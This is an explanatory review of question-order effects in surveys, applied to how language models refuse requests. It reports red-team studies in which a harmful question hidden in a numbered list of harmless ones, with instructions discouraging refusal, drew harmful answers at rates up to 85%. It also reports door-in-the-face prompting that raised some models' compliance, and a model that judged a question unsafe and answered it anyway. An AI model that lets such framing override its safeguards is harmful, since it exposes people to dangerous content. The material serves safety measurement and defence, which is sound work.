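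The distance between questions can also matter. Victor Ottati and colleagues asked people whether a popular group (a parent-teacher association) or an unpopular one (the Ku Klux Klan) should have the right to speak freely in public, then asked the same about citizens in general. When eight unrelated items separated the questions, people supported free speech in general more after the question about the popular group. When the questions were adjacent, the effect reversed. Schwarz and Bless suggest that people who had just answered about the Klan either noticed its influence or avoided repeating themselves. In a list, a harmful item could likewise have opposite effects on refusal of the item directly below it and of an item eight places down. Recording only whether an item has a harmful neighbour may therefore be too coarse.

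### Treating both sides alike

Answers can also become more alike because people want to be fair. In the late 1940s Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit reporters from Communist countries and let them send home the news as they saw it. They also asked whether Communist countries should do the same for American reporters. People who had just said American reporters should have this right were more willing to grant it to Communist ones. Survey researchers call this the norm of even-handedness.

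The result is assimilation, but it can be explained without the inclusion/exclusion model. Respondents only have to notice that the two questions are mirror images and that different answers would look hypocritical. They don't have to think of Communist reporters as a kind of American reporter. The first answer therefore matters more than the facts the first question brings to mind.

Classic effects like this one don't appear everywhere. When Tobias Stark and colleagues repeated two of the old question-order experiments in the United States and 11 other countries, they found stronger effects in more individualistic countries and only weak evidence that the effects generalise. A norm that depends on culture may also depend on how a developer trained a model.

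### Questions seen together and questions seen in turn

People answering on paper can read ahead or go back and change an answer, so a later question can affect an earlier answer, which can't happen on the telephone once the answer has been given. Bishop, Hippler and colleagues (1987) therefore expected order effects to shrink or vanish on paper. In *A comparison of response effects in self-administered and telephone surveys*, they gave the same questions to students in Cincinnati and Mannheim, some by telephone and some on paper.

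The Germans answered a pair of questions about limiting Japanese imports to Germany and German exports to Japan. On the telephone, support for limiting German exports rose if the question about Japanese imports came first, as even-handedness would suggest. On paper, the order made no difference, and support for limiting exports was considerable in both orders, apparently because the students noticed the symmetry whichever question came first. The American students showed the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

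In *Subsequent questions may influence answers to preceding questions in mail surveys*, Schwarz and Hippler (1994) then tried questions that don't appeal to fairness. In late 1991 they asked 412 German adults how much they would donate to the suffering population of Russia. Two questions about taxes and welfare spending in Germany came just before or just after the donation question.

| Mean donation offered (deutschmarks) | Donation question first | Tax questions first |
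|---|---|---|
| By telephone | 45.22 | 28.97 |
| By mail | 21.05 | 25.66 |

Telephone respondents offered more than a third less when the tax questions came first. By mail, offers were low in both orders and did not differ significantly from the telephone offers made after the tax questions. The evidence that order mattered more by telephone than by mail is only marginal (p < .08), but the pattern matches what Bishop and colleagues had found. Schwarz and Hippler conclude that context can affect answers even when question order makes no difference. The tax questions seem to have lowered the mail respondents' offers even when those questions came second.

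The same can happen with refusals. Suppose a model refuses the lock question 40% of the time when it is asked alone, and 60% of the time when it is in a list with two questions about burglar alarms, whether it comes first or last. The position effect is zero, but the list has raised the refusal rate by 20 points. An experimenter who only shuffled the list would conclude that context made no difference. She also has to ask the question alone to find the effect.

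People don't always read ahead, though. Bishop and colleagues had no direct evidence that people read ahead, and they mention a study by Ayidiya where the order effect for the reporter questions also appeared in a mail survey.

#### Grids and separate screens

Web surveys make the comparison easier because they can show questions together in a grid or one per screen. *How does question order impact survey responses?* (Jones, 2024) describes an experiment for the polling company YouGov in which 2,000 American adults rated how favourably they viewed the Democratic and Republican parties, on a scale from −3 to +3. Each respondent saw the parties in random order, either on one screen or on two.

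On separate screens, people who rated the opposing party first rated their own party about half a point lower than people who started with their own. As in the Gallup poll, the lower rating pulled down the higher one. People rated the opposing party slightly better after rating their own, but this difference was not significant. In the grid, order had no significant effect on either rating. Supporters who only leaned towards a party showed a larger effect than firm partisans. Jones had not planned that comparison, but it fits the idea that context matters most to people without settled opinions.

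*A comparison of question order effects on item-by-item and grid formats* (2022) reports a similar difference from an online panel in Hungary. Respondents said how far they agreed that social benefits prevent widespread poverty. An item claiming that benefits make people lazy came after the poverty item, directly before it, or before it with one item about the economy in between. Some respondents saw each item on its own page and others saw them all in one grid. The researchers dropped the 275 of 1,100 respondents who had used phones, because phones couldn't show the grid.

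On separate pages, people who saw the laziness item first agreed less that benefits prevent poverty, and the extra item in between didn't remove the effect. In the grid, order made no significant difference. The study compared every group with the one that saw the original order in a grid, so the two groups that differed significantly from it had both a different order and a different format. But people who saw the original order on separate pages did not differ significantly from that comparison group, so format alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

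The Hungarian study and the donation study both found that order stopped mattering when people saw the questions together, but for what look like opposite reasons. Whichever order the questions came in, the mail respondents in Germany answered as if they had read the tax questions, while the Hungarians with a grid answered as if they had not taken in the laziness item. The Hungarian researchers suggest that people think less about each item in a grid. This fits their finding that the order effect on separate pages was clearest among conscientious people and people interested in politics, who presumably read more carefully. However, people in the grid were no more likely to skip the question or give the same answer to every item, which counts against the suggestion. The YouGov result is compatible with either reason.

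Showing items together rather than one at a time can also reverse a context effect. Douglas Wedell and colleagues had people rate the attractiveness of faces. An unattractive face made the others look better when the faces appeared one after another (contrast), but made its partner look worse when they appeared in pairs (assimilation). Schwarz and Bless take this to mean that people treat things they see together as a unit.

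In a numbered list, as in a paper questionnaire, a later item can affect the answer to an earlier one. But a model can't go back and change its answer to item 1 after reaching item 10, as a person filling in a questionnaire can. When requests are sent one per turn, as in a telephone survey, each request can affect only later answers. We should not expect an effect found in one format to have the same size, or even the same direction, in the other.

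### Counting disagreements instead of yeses

So far the evidence has concerned how answers to one question shift. For two yes-or-no questions A and B, write AB for the order in which A comes first and BA for the reverse. The order effect on A is the change in its share of yeses when it comes second instead of first:

$$OE_A = P_{BA}(A = \text{yes}) - P_{AB}(A = \text{yes})$$

With the Gallup figures, this is 57 − 50 = +7 points for Clinton, and the matching calculation for Gore gives 60 − 68 = −8. These numbers treat each question separately. They don't show how many people gave the same answer to both questions, which is where a surprising regularity appears. Let

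$$q = P_{AB}(\text{the two answers differ}) - P_{BA}(\text{the two answers differ})$$

The QQ equality is q = 0, so the chance that someone says yes to one question and no to the other is the same in both orders. QQ stands for "quantum question", because Zheng Wang and Jerome Busemeyer derived the equality from a model of judgment that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement. The model doesn't require quantum processes in the brain. Ordinary probability theory doesn't imply the equality, since different people answer in each order, but Wang and colleagues found that it held closely across 72 datasets, mostly from national surveys.

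In the Gallup poll, for example, Kang reports that 22.1% of people gave different answers about the two men when the questions came in one order and 22.5% when they came in the other, although the ratings themselves moved by 7 and 8 points.

Asking about Gore first moved some people from calling neither man honest to calling both honest. The shares of "honest" answers for the two men add up to 110 points when Clinton came first (50 + 60) and 125 when Gore came first (68 + 57). Someone who called both men honest counts twice in that sum, and someone who called only one honest counts once. About 22% called only one honest in either order, so the extra 15 points must come from roughly seven more people in every hundred calling both honest.

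It's tempting to take the equality as evidence for the quantum model, but Kang proves that a much simpler mechanism also satisfies it. Suppose that a person repeats her first answer with probability r, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. If a and b are the shares who say yes to each question when it comes first, then

$$P(\text{the two answers differ}) = (1 - r)\,[\,a(1-b) + (1-a)b\,]$$

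Swapping a and b leaves this unchanged, so the equality holds for any r. The mechanism also produces assimilation, because the second question's rate moves a fraction r of the way towards the first's. With r = 0.4, Clinton would rise from 50% to 57.2% and Gore would fall from 68% to 60.8%, very close to what Gallup found. But the formula then predicts that 30% of people would answer the two questions differently, and Gallup found 22%. Simple repetition also predicts larger order effects for pairs of questions whose rates are further apart, but Wang and colleagues found almost no such relation in the larger human datasets (a correlation of 0.04).

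### Order effects in models that hardly vary

Kang ran the same test on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open language model from Alibaba. Ten of the 18 question pairs came from old surveys, three were copies of those with the names changed, and five were new. For each pair, Kang asked one question and read off the probability that the model gave to each of the two possible answers. Kang then put each answer into the conversation in turn, asked the other question after it, and repeated everything in the reverse order. This gives the probability of every combination of answers without sampling thousands of replies.

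Thirteen pairs violated the equality by more than the allowed margin of 0.02, and five satisfied it. We can learn little from either result about how the model works, because its answers were nearly deterministic for 17 of the 18 pairs, with one answer having a probability above 99% at more than half of the points measured. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent from the year of the original poll barely helped, since its answers were still nearly deterministic for seven of the eight pairs that Kang tested this way.

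If a model always gives the same answers when the questions come in the same order, its two answers in each order either always differ or never do, so q can only be −1, 0 or 1. A model that says yes to everything satisfies the equality, and so does one that says yes to both questions in one order and no to both in the other. Kang found a pair of questions close to the second case. With one question first, the model always said no to both. In the other order, it said yes to both 39% of the time and no to both the rest of the time. The order effect was 39 percentage points for each question, but q was zero.

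Order still had an effect despite saturation. For one of the new pairs, asking a question second instead of first raised the probability of yes by 99 points. The answer labels also affected the results. For the 13 pairs where the model had to reply with the letter A or B, Kang swapped the letters as a check. The swap alone changed the verdict on the equality for 4 pairs, and for another it moved q from −0.56 to +0.92. These results all come from one 4-billion-parameter model that had to answer with a single label, and Kang doesn't generalise to other models.

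Poll percentages also differ from refusal rates, whatever the questions. When half of Gallup's respondents call Clinton honest, probably half the people would say yes fairly reliably and the other half would say no. When a model refuses half the time, a single system is giving both answers. Sampling it a thousand times doesn't produce a thousand respondents, so a pattern found in populations may not hold for it.

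#### A comparison with people

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open models with 843 Americans who had said how strongly they would support affordable housing an eighth of a mile from their homes and two miles away. Some respondents were asked about the near project first and others about the far one, and the model data also covered both orders. The main measure was how much more homeowners' support dropped than renters' when the project moved closer. For people it was −0.285 on a four-point scale. Qwen 2.5 14B, playing respondents with assigned parties and housing situations, came closest with −0.242.

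That close match appears only when the two orders are averaged. Order had a large effect on Qwen's figure, which was 0.367 higher when the near project came first. Since the two orders were equally common, this implies values of about −0.06 with the near project first and −0.43 with the far project first, neither of which is close to the human result. Three other models also shifted significantly, by between 0.100 and 0.367 in one direction or the other.

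Order changed the models' answers, but Cai and colleagues warn against concluding that models are more sensitive to order than people are, because they never tested that difference directly. The shift for people was 0.036, which is not distinguishable from zero. However, the margin of error is about 0.2 either way, so people could have an order effect as large as those of two of the models.

### Assimilation and contrast in refusals

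To apply the two terms to refusal, we compare an item's refusal rate in a list with its rate alone, and check whether it has moved towards or away from the rates at which the model refuses its neighbours when they are alone. Suppose that a model refuses an item 60% of the time alone:

| Neighbours' refusal rate alone | Item's refusal rate in the list | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | assimilation |
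| 5% | 75% | contrast |
| 95% | 75% | assimilation |
| 95% | 40% | contrast |

A drop in refusals isn't assimilation in itself, and a rise isn't contrast. Both depend on the company. To compare lists, it helps to express the shift as a share of the distance between the item and its neighbours. In the notation used earlier, with $\bar{p}(C)$ for the neighbours' average refusal rate alone,

$$s = \frac{p(i, k, C) - p(i)}{\bar{p}(C) - p(i)}$$

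A positive s indicates assimilation, and a negative s indicates contrast. At s = 1, the model refuses the item as often as it refuses the neighbours alone. In the first row, s is (40 − 60) / (5 − 60), or about 0.36. In the second, it is about −0.27. If the item and its neighbours have the same refusal rate alone, s is undefined because the denominator is zero.

These definitions give the direction of a shift but don't identify its cause. Suppose the model refuses an item 60% of the time when it is sent alone and 40% of the time in a list, whether its neighbours are harmless or are requests the model nearly always refuses. Under the table's definitions, the shift is assimilation among the harmless neighbours and contrast among the others. The simpler explanation is that being in a list lowers refusal whatever the neighbours are, perhaps because of an instruction about format. Comparing two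 sets of neighbours in the same format (the neighbour effect in the notation) separates these explanations.

Saturation can hide contrast while leaving assimilation visible. If a model refuses an item 98% of the time when it appears alone, contrast with harmless neighbours can raise that rate by only 2 points, while assimilation could lower it by as much as 93 points. A test that places clearly harmful requests among clearly harmless ones would therefore find mostly assimilation, even if contrast were just as common among borderline requests.

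The refusal rates of harmless neighbours can change too, as Gore's rating did. For example, a model might refuse one borderline item 60% of the time and each of four harmless items 5% of the time when they are asked alone. If the borderline item's rate falls to 40% in a list with the others, and each harmless item's rate rises to 10%, all five have assimilated, but the average refusal rate stays at 16%.

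## Measured effects of position and neighbours on refusal in numbered lists

Kim and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether refusals shift in these ways. They put one harmful question in a numbered list of harmless ones and recorded how often models gave a harmful answer to it. Because they were looking for a security weakness, they didn't count refusals or report what happened to the harmless questions.

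### The same question alone and in a list

The tests covered three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Phi-4) and three commercial ones (GPT-5.3 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash). The commercial results date from 11 April 2026 and apply to the versions offered then. The harmful questions came from two public test sets, JailbreakBench (100 questions) and StrongREJECT (313). Each list in the main experiment had twelve items, one of them harmful.

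The safety classifiers Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and BeaverDam graded the replies. A reply counted as a harmful answer if at least two of them labelled it harmful. Kim and colleagues compared these majority labels with GPT-5.3 Chat's labels and found that they matched on 94% of replies.

When the six models received the harmful questions alone, with no added text, each gave harmful answers to at most 2% of them. When the questions were in lists, the models' rates ranged from 52% to 82% on JailbreakBench and from 41% to 85% on StrongREJECT.

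The lists also came with instructions that discouraged refusal, and these might have caused the whole difference. To test this, Kim and colleagues sent four of the models the harmful questions alone, with the same instructions.

| Harmful answers, JailbreakBench | Llama 3.1 | Phi-4 | GPT-5.3 | Claude 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Alone, with the instructions | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
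| In a list, with the instructions | 55% | 65% | 52% | 66% |

Under identical instructions, the refusal rate was 1–3% when questions were asked alone and 52–66% when they were in a list. With 100 questions, sampling error is about ten points either way, so chance can't explain the gap.

The models always chose the most probable next token, and each question got one reply. Llama's 55% therefore means it answered 55 of the 100 questions in a list. It doesn't measure how often Llama would answer any one of them if asked repeatedly. The results show how many questions went from safe to harmful replies, but not how close the others came to changing.

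We also can't subtract these rates from 100 to get refusal rates, because a model can skip an item or answer it harmlessly. Most of the change in the table probably comes from fewer refusals, since Kim and colleagues say the models reliably refuse these questions when they are asked alone. This assumption is less safe for smaller differences between lists.

Qwen gave harmful answers to 82% of the JailbreakBench questions in lists with its reasoning mode off, and to 65% with it on. In the reasoning that Kim and colleagues examined, the model identified the question as unsafe and considered refusing it, but then answered.

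#### Batches on a server

Companies that run models often process prompts from different users at the same time to save computing power, and such a group of prompts is also called a "batch". The model never reads one user's text while answering another, but the grouping can slightly change the rounding in the calculations.

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether this kind of batching changes refusals. In three small models, automatic graders reported changes on about 0.5% of the safety prompts. A manual review found that only 17 of 63 suspected changes were genuine, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. A separate test found no overall effect from which prompts shared a batch, but it could only have detected an effect of about 5 points or more, and it confirmed that the prompts had run together in only 22%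 of cases. This kind of noise is far too small to explain the results with lists.

### From first place to last

Kim and colleagues also moved the harmful question around in lists of seven, using three of the models.

| Place of the harmful question | Llama 3.1 | Phi-4 | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 41% | 37% | 51% |
| 2nd | 48% | 17% | 54% |
| 4th | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| 6th | 19% | 4% | 39% |
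| 7th | 5% | 3% | 33% |

All three models gave the fewest harmful answers when the harmful question came last. If this means they refused it most often there, it is a recency effect on the question's own refusal rate. The experiment can't show whether a harmful question at the end also has more influence on how the model treats the other items.

The rate of harmful answers fell in a different pattern for each model. Phi-4's rate fell by more than half between first and second place, while Llama's stayed high until fourth place and then dropped steeply. GPT-5.3's rate fell gradually, and the model still gave harmful answers to a third of the questions in last place. Llama and GPT-5.3 both peaked in second place, but only by seven and three questions out of 100, respectively, so the peaks may be due to chance.

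When the harmful question came last in the list, the two open models, Llama and Phi-4, were almost back to their rates for the same questions asked alone with the instructions (3% and 1%). GPT-5.3 was still far above its corresponding rate of 1%.

#### What else changes with position

In a list of fixed length, an item's position determines how many items come before and after it. The first of seven items, for example, always has six after it. The results could therefore depend on how early the question comes, how many harmless requests follow it, or how many answers the model has written before reaching it. Separating these effects requires lists of different lengths.

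The main experiment used longer lists, so it allows a rough comparison. Phi-4 gave harmful answers to 37% of the questions placed first in a list of seven and 65% of those placed first in a list of twelve. Nothing came before the question in either list, so the five extra items after it probably made the difference. For the other two models, the question came second in both experiments, and the rate of harmful answers hardly changed with the longer list, going from 48% to 55% for Llama and from 54% to 52% for GPT-5.3. The number of items after the question may matter for some models and not for others.

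The headline figures also depend on position, because the main experiment used early positions, the first for Phi-4 and the second for the other models. For two models, Kim and colleagues report averages over different positions as the baseline for a retraining experiment that cut the rates to below 1%.

| Harmful answers in lists of twelve | Early place | Average over places |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, JailbreakBench | 55% | 41% |
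| Llama 3.1, StrongREJECT | 71% | 49% |
| Phi-4, JailbreakBench | 65% | 28% |
| Phi-4, StrongREJECT | 69% | 35% |

The averages are the better estimate for a list in random order. They are still far above the rates for questions asked alone, though Phi-4's averages are about half its headline figures.

#### Length without more questions

A longer list is also a longer text, and other researchers have found that models become less safe as their input grows. Kim and colleagues therefore kept the list at twelve questions and padded it with irrelevant text, from 936 tokens to 4,000. Qwen's harmful answer rate went from 82% to 79%. The rate had limited room to rise, but the result suggests that the amount of text isn't what lowers refusal.

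Adding questions raised the rate steeply in short lists and then had less and less effect. Between 12 and 90 questions, the rate didn't rise for either Llama or Qwen. Llama's rate started at 55%, so it had plenty of room to rise.

In another comparison, when the harmful question followed 12 or 128 harmless maths questions with answers supplied, Llama gave no harmful answers. Perhaps the other questions lower refusal only when the model still has to answer them. However, the comparison used an existing method with its own set-up, so the number of unanswered questions may not have been the only difference.

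### Different neighbours

Kim and colleagues also changed the harmful question's neighbours, in two main ways.

The first change replaced the unrelated harmless questions with harmless questions on the same subject as the harmful one. Models gave fewer harmful answers with the related questions.

| Harmful answers, JailbreakBench | Unrelated neighbours | Related neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 55% | 31% |
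| Phi-4 | 65% | 12% |
| GPT-5.3 | 52% | 42% |

Phi-4 changed by 53 points and GPT-5.3 by only 10, which is close to the sampling error. The kind of unrelated question mattered less. Across four sources of harmless questions, the rate ranged from 42% to 57% for Llama and from 72% to 82% for Qwen.

It isn't clear why the related questions had a different effect. A language model wrote them, and Kim and colleagues don't report how often the tested models refuse them when they are asked alone. Models tend to over-refuse harmless questions about dangerous subjects. If the tested models would have refused some of the related questions alone, the extra refusals of the harmful question would be assimilation towards more suspicious neighbours. Otherwise, the shared subject must have had an effect of its own, perhaps by making the harmful question easier to recognise.

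The second change was to add more harmful questions while keeping the list at twelve.

| Harmful questions in the list | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 52% |
| 2 | 45% | 9% |
| 3 | 32% | 0% |

Adding one more harmful question to the list cut GPT-5.3's harmful answers from half of cases to fewer than one in ten. This also looks like assimilation, since the models refuse nearly all such questions when these are asked alone.

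Each added harmful question replaced a harmless one, so the lists had eleven, ten and nine harmless questions. The loss of harmless neighbours is unlikely to have raised refusal, because GPT-5.3 had much the same rate in shorter lists with six harmless neighbours as it did with eleven. Losing one harmless neighbour can't plausibly explain a fall of 43 points.

The scoring is a bigger uncertainty. Kim and colleagues don't say whether a list with three harmful questions counted as a success if the model answered any of them, or only if it answered a particular one. Under the second rule, the model could have answered the other two without affecting the score, so the zero for GPT-5.3 would be weaker evidence about the list as a whole.

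Neighbours that aren't harmful can also affect the other answers. Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, found that an instruction inside one item can alter a model's answers to the rest of the list.

### Lists without instructions against refusing

The table comparing questions alone and in lists omits one of the four conditions needed for a full comparison, a list without the instructions that discourage refusal. Every list in the study included those instructions, so we can't tell from the results what happens when someone simply types ten questions into a chat window and one of them is harmful.

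The instructions added only about one point to the rates for questions asked alone, but they may have had a larger effect in the lists. The table is consistent with a plain list giving a harmful answer rate of either 3% or 50%. At 3%, neither the list nor the instructions would have much effect without the other, whereas at 50%, the list alone would account for nearly all of the effect.

Instructions of this sort do affect refusals in other tasks. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), several older models more often refused to rate a text's offensiveness when the prompt didn't force them to answer. With the least forceful prompts, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time and Qwen 1.5 32B refused 52%. The difference was smaller for politeness ratings and almost absent when the models judged whether one sentence follows from another.

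Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, ran a similar test with hateful passages that models had to translate. Telling the models to skip any safety check raised GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful replies by 23 percentage points and hardly changed the rates of the other five. Telling them to make a safety check first had a much larger effect, bringing five of the six models below 5% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 100% to 28%. The effect of discouraging refusal therefore seems to depend on the model, so we can't use an estimate from one experiment to fill the gap in another.

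### How much depends on the grader

The measured rate of harmful answers depends on the grader as well as the model. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), one language model graded replies using twelve different prompts. The harmful answer rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and most of the variation came from rewording prompts that were meant to be equivalent.

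Using another test's scoring method can change the results even more. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), one set of questions produced an unsafe rate of 97% with its own scoring method and about 12% with JailbreakBench's. Kim and colleagues used JailbreakBench's questions but their own three graders, so their rates aren't directly comparable with JailbreakBench results from other studies.

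Comparisons within Kim and colleagues' study are more reliable, as long as the graders make the same errors in every condition. Those errors could vary with position. Fandina, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *How Safe is Your Safety Metric?*, joined several replies and found that safety graders often labelled the result safe if the safe content came first, whatever followed it. Kim and colleagues showed their graders the original harmful question, but they don't say whether the graders read the whole reply or only the answer to that question.

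If the graders read whole replies, a harmful answer might look safer to them after six harmless ones than at the top. The graders would then account for part of the fall in flagged replies between first place and last. They still caught some harmful answers in last place, where they flagged a third of GPT-5.3's replies.

The result for several harmful questions has a similar problem, because Fandina and colleagues also found that graders sometimes judged harmful replies correctly one by one but called them safe when joined together. The large gap between asking a question alone and asking it in a list is much harder to explain by grading errors, because harmless text around a harmful answer should make graders underestimate the rate of harmful answers in lists.

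### Evidence from related tasks

We found no independent study of refusal in ordinary lists that mix harmful and harmless requests. Of the two closest studies, one gives the model a single task instead of separate requests, and the other measures whether models recognise harmful text, not whether they refuse.

#### Translating several passages

In the first, Chu and colleagues asked six older models to translate a text made up of five passages of about 100 tokens each, one hateful and four harmless. They tested each of 94 hateful passages in all five positions. Two people graded each response, because the researchers had found automatic graders unreliable when the position or amount of harmful content changed.

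Llama 3 produced harmful translations most often when the hateful passage came third (80%), and Llama 2 when it came fourth (51%). Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo also had their highest rates when the passage was in the middle, and their lowest when it came last. These results agree with Kim and colleagues that harmful answers are hard to get when the request comes last, but not that they are easiest to get when it comes early.

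The two models that rarely refused anything, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo, showed the opposite pattern, with fewer harmful translations when the passage was in the middle. The researchers read the replies and found that the models had left out the middle passage rather than refused to translate it. An automatic count of harmful answers would make this look like safer behaviour, so a fall in such a count doesn't always mean a rise in refusal.

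Chu and colleagues also varied how much of a ten-passage text was hateful. As the share rose from 10% to 100%, harmful translations fell by 29 to 49 points in four of the six models. As in the lists, raising the share of harmful content also reduced the amount of harmless content.

Another of their comparisons avoids this problem because it has no harmless passages. Some texts consisted of copies of one hateful passage, while others combined it with different hateful passages. With five passages, GPT-4 Turbo's rate was 30 points lower when they were all different. Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 also had lower rates with more varied passages. This is good evidence that harmful neighbours can raise refusal by themselves, and that repeating one passage has less effect than adding different ones.

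The comparison with lists is limited because declining to translate one passage isn't the same as refusing a separate request, and a model may reasonably treat five passages as one document. Translating hate speech can also be legitimate work for a court or a content moderator, so some people would call a refusal here an over-refusal.

#### Finding the harmful sentences

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave numbered lists of sentences to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and asked for the numbers of the sentences that were toxic, offensive or hateful. They also showed the models each sentence alone and asked for a yes or no. The experiment measures recognition of harmful content rather than refusal, because it didn't ask the models to do anything harmful.

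The models recognised fewer of the harmful sentences in a list than when each appeared alone. Llama 3 also found fewer of them when the researchers added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones the same. This fits the finding that refusal falls as a list of requests grows, at least up to a point.

The position results are harder to reconcile. Llama 3 detected harmful sentences most often when they were in the first third of the list and least often when they were in the last third. The models that Kim and colleagues tested gave the most harmful answers to early items, although models that refused whatever they recognised as harmful would refuse those items most often. The two studies used different models and different harmful material, so their results don't contradict each other, but they do mean that we can't predict a model's refusals from how well it spots harmful items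 at each position.

### What happens to the harmless items

A model that refuses all twelve items gets the same safety score in these experiments as one that refuses only the harmful question, but it also refuses eleven harmless items. Kim and colleagues don't report how many replies of each kind occurred. They could have counted them without further experiments, since their JailbreakBench lists contained 1,100 harmless items per model.

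In a test of three models on lists of school maths problems with no harmful question, Llama's accuracy fell from 83% with one problem at a time to 76% with twelve, while Phi-4's and GPT-5.3's changed by at most one percentage point. A list of twelve therefore doesn't by itself stop these models from answering harmless questions. The test doesn't show whether they refuse harmless questions when one of the twelve is harmful, and we found no study that measures this kind of over-refusal.

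In the recognition experiment, Ghorbanpour and Fraser showed Llama 3 one sentence at a time from a collection in which 38% of the sentences were hate speech, and the model flagged 71% of the sentences. When the sentences were in lists, the share it flagged was much closer to the true share, so the list format seems to have made the model less likely to flag harmless sentences. But as the harmful share of a list rose towards half, the model wrongly flagged more of the harmless sentences. If refusals followed the same pattern, the model would be less likely to refuse a harmless request in a mostly harmless list than the same request asked alone, but this advantage would disappear as the number of harmful neighbours grew.

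## Refusal after an earlier request was answered or refused

In a sequence, the model's earlier replies are part of the input for the next request. Experimenters call the effect of an earlier request, or of the reply to it, on a later one carry-over. After a refusal, a model might keep refusing, or it might be more likely to answer the next request because that request looks modest by comparison. Research on people suggests that refusing one request can make them more likely to agree to the next.

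### Asking for too much first

In the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes the smaller request they wanted granted all along. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested it in 1975 on 72 students at Arizona State University. When they asked students only to take a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo, 16.7% agreed. Other students first refused a request to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre every week for two years, and 50.0% of them then agreed to the zoo trip.

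Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated the experiment in Germany and found similar rates. People who had refused the large request agreed to the small one more often than people who heard only the small one. They also agreed more often than people who had first heard another small request, so being asked twice doesn't explain the effect. Genschow describes the replication in *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The team approached 410 people on the University of Cologne campus, far more than in the original.

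The average effect across studies is much smaller. In *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), Thomas Feeley combined 89 comparisons of whether people said yes and 53 of whether they did what they were asked. The correlations between using the technique and getting compliance were 0.14 and 0.08. For two groups of equal size, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2\sqrt{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}}$$

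where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of people who comply with and without the technique, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two. Cialdini's percentages give a correlation of about 0.35. If half of all the people comply, a correlation of 0.14 means a rise from 43% to 57%, and one of 0.08 means a rise from 46% to 54%.

Cialdini proposed that the person asking seems to have made a concession, so people feel they should make one in return. Other psychologists have proposed guilt, a sense of social responsibility, or a contrast between the two requests, and they still disagree. According to Jordan's review of the research, the technique works when the same person makes both requests without a delay and for a good cause. If the first request is outrageous, people can be less willing to agree to the smaller one than if they had heard it alone.

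### One question after four different openings

In August 2026, Jordan tried the technique on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each of the 60 questions asked for an unfavourable opinion about real institutions of one type, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its long-standing problems. Jordan asked every model every question in four conditions.

| Condition | What comes before the question |
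|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing |
| Harmless question | A factual question on the same topic, such as what services advertising agencies offer |
| Larger version | A request to rank every advertising agency by complacency, call the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagrees a fool or brainwashed |
| Unrelated refusal | The same kind of large request about something else, such as funeral providers |

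The models wrote their own replies to the opening requests, and the wording of the test question never changed. Jordan ran ten conversations per question in each condition, or 600 per model. The figures below show compliance, the share of conversations in which both graders agreed that the model had given the opinion.

| Compliance | Alone | After harmless question | After larger version | After unrelated refusal |
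|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | 13.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
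| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | 2.0% |

(The last column comes from a separate set of conversations. Jordan repeated the "alone" and "larger version" conditions in that set, and the rates came out within about two points of those shown.)

The conversations not counted as compliant include refusals, partial answers, requests for clarification and cases where the graders disagreed. This affects Gemini 3 Flash most, since the graders disagreed on 20–28% of its replies.

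Asking for the larger version first more than doubled compliance on Opus 5, from 29.3% to 65.8%, and almost eliminated it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 24.7% to 1.7%. The two models complied at similar rates without the larger request first, so their starting points don't explain the difference. Compliance rose on Opus 5 and fell on Gemini 3.1 Pro for 29 of the 60 questions, and rose on both models for only two.

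Across the nine models, compliance rose significantly on four, fell significantly on three and showed no clear change on two. The four with increases are all Anthropic models, but compliance fell by 16 points on Haiku 4.5, which is also an Anthropic model. The decreases don't seem to come from models recognising a trick, since none of the 5,400 replies to questions that followed a larger version mentioned a persuasion technique.

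Jordan kept only questions that Opus 5 refused at least once in four attempts when they were asked alone. Some of those refusals would have happened by chance, so Opus 5 would tend to comply more often when asked again, whatever request came before. Jordan avoided this by measuring the refusal rate for questions asked alone again during the experiment.

The 60 questions are all of one kind, and AI models helped write them. Jordan makes no claim about persuasion in general. The companies can change eight of the nine models without renaming them, so repeating the experiment might give different results.

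### Harmless questions and unrelated refusals

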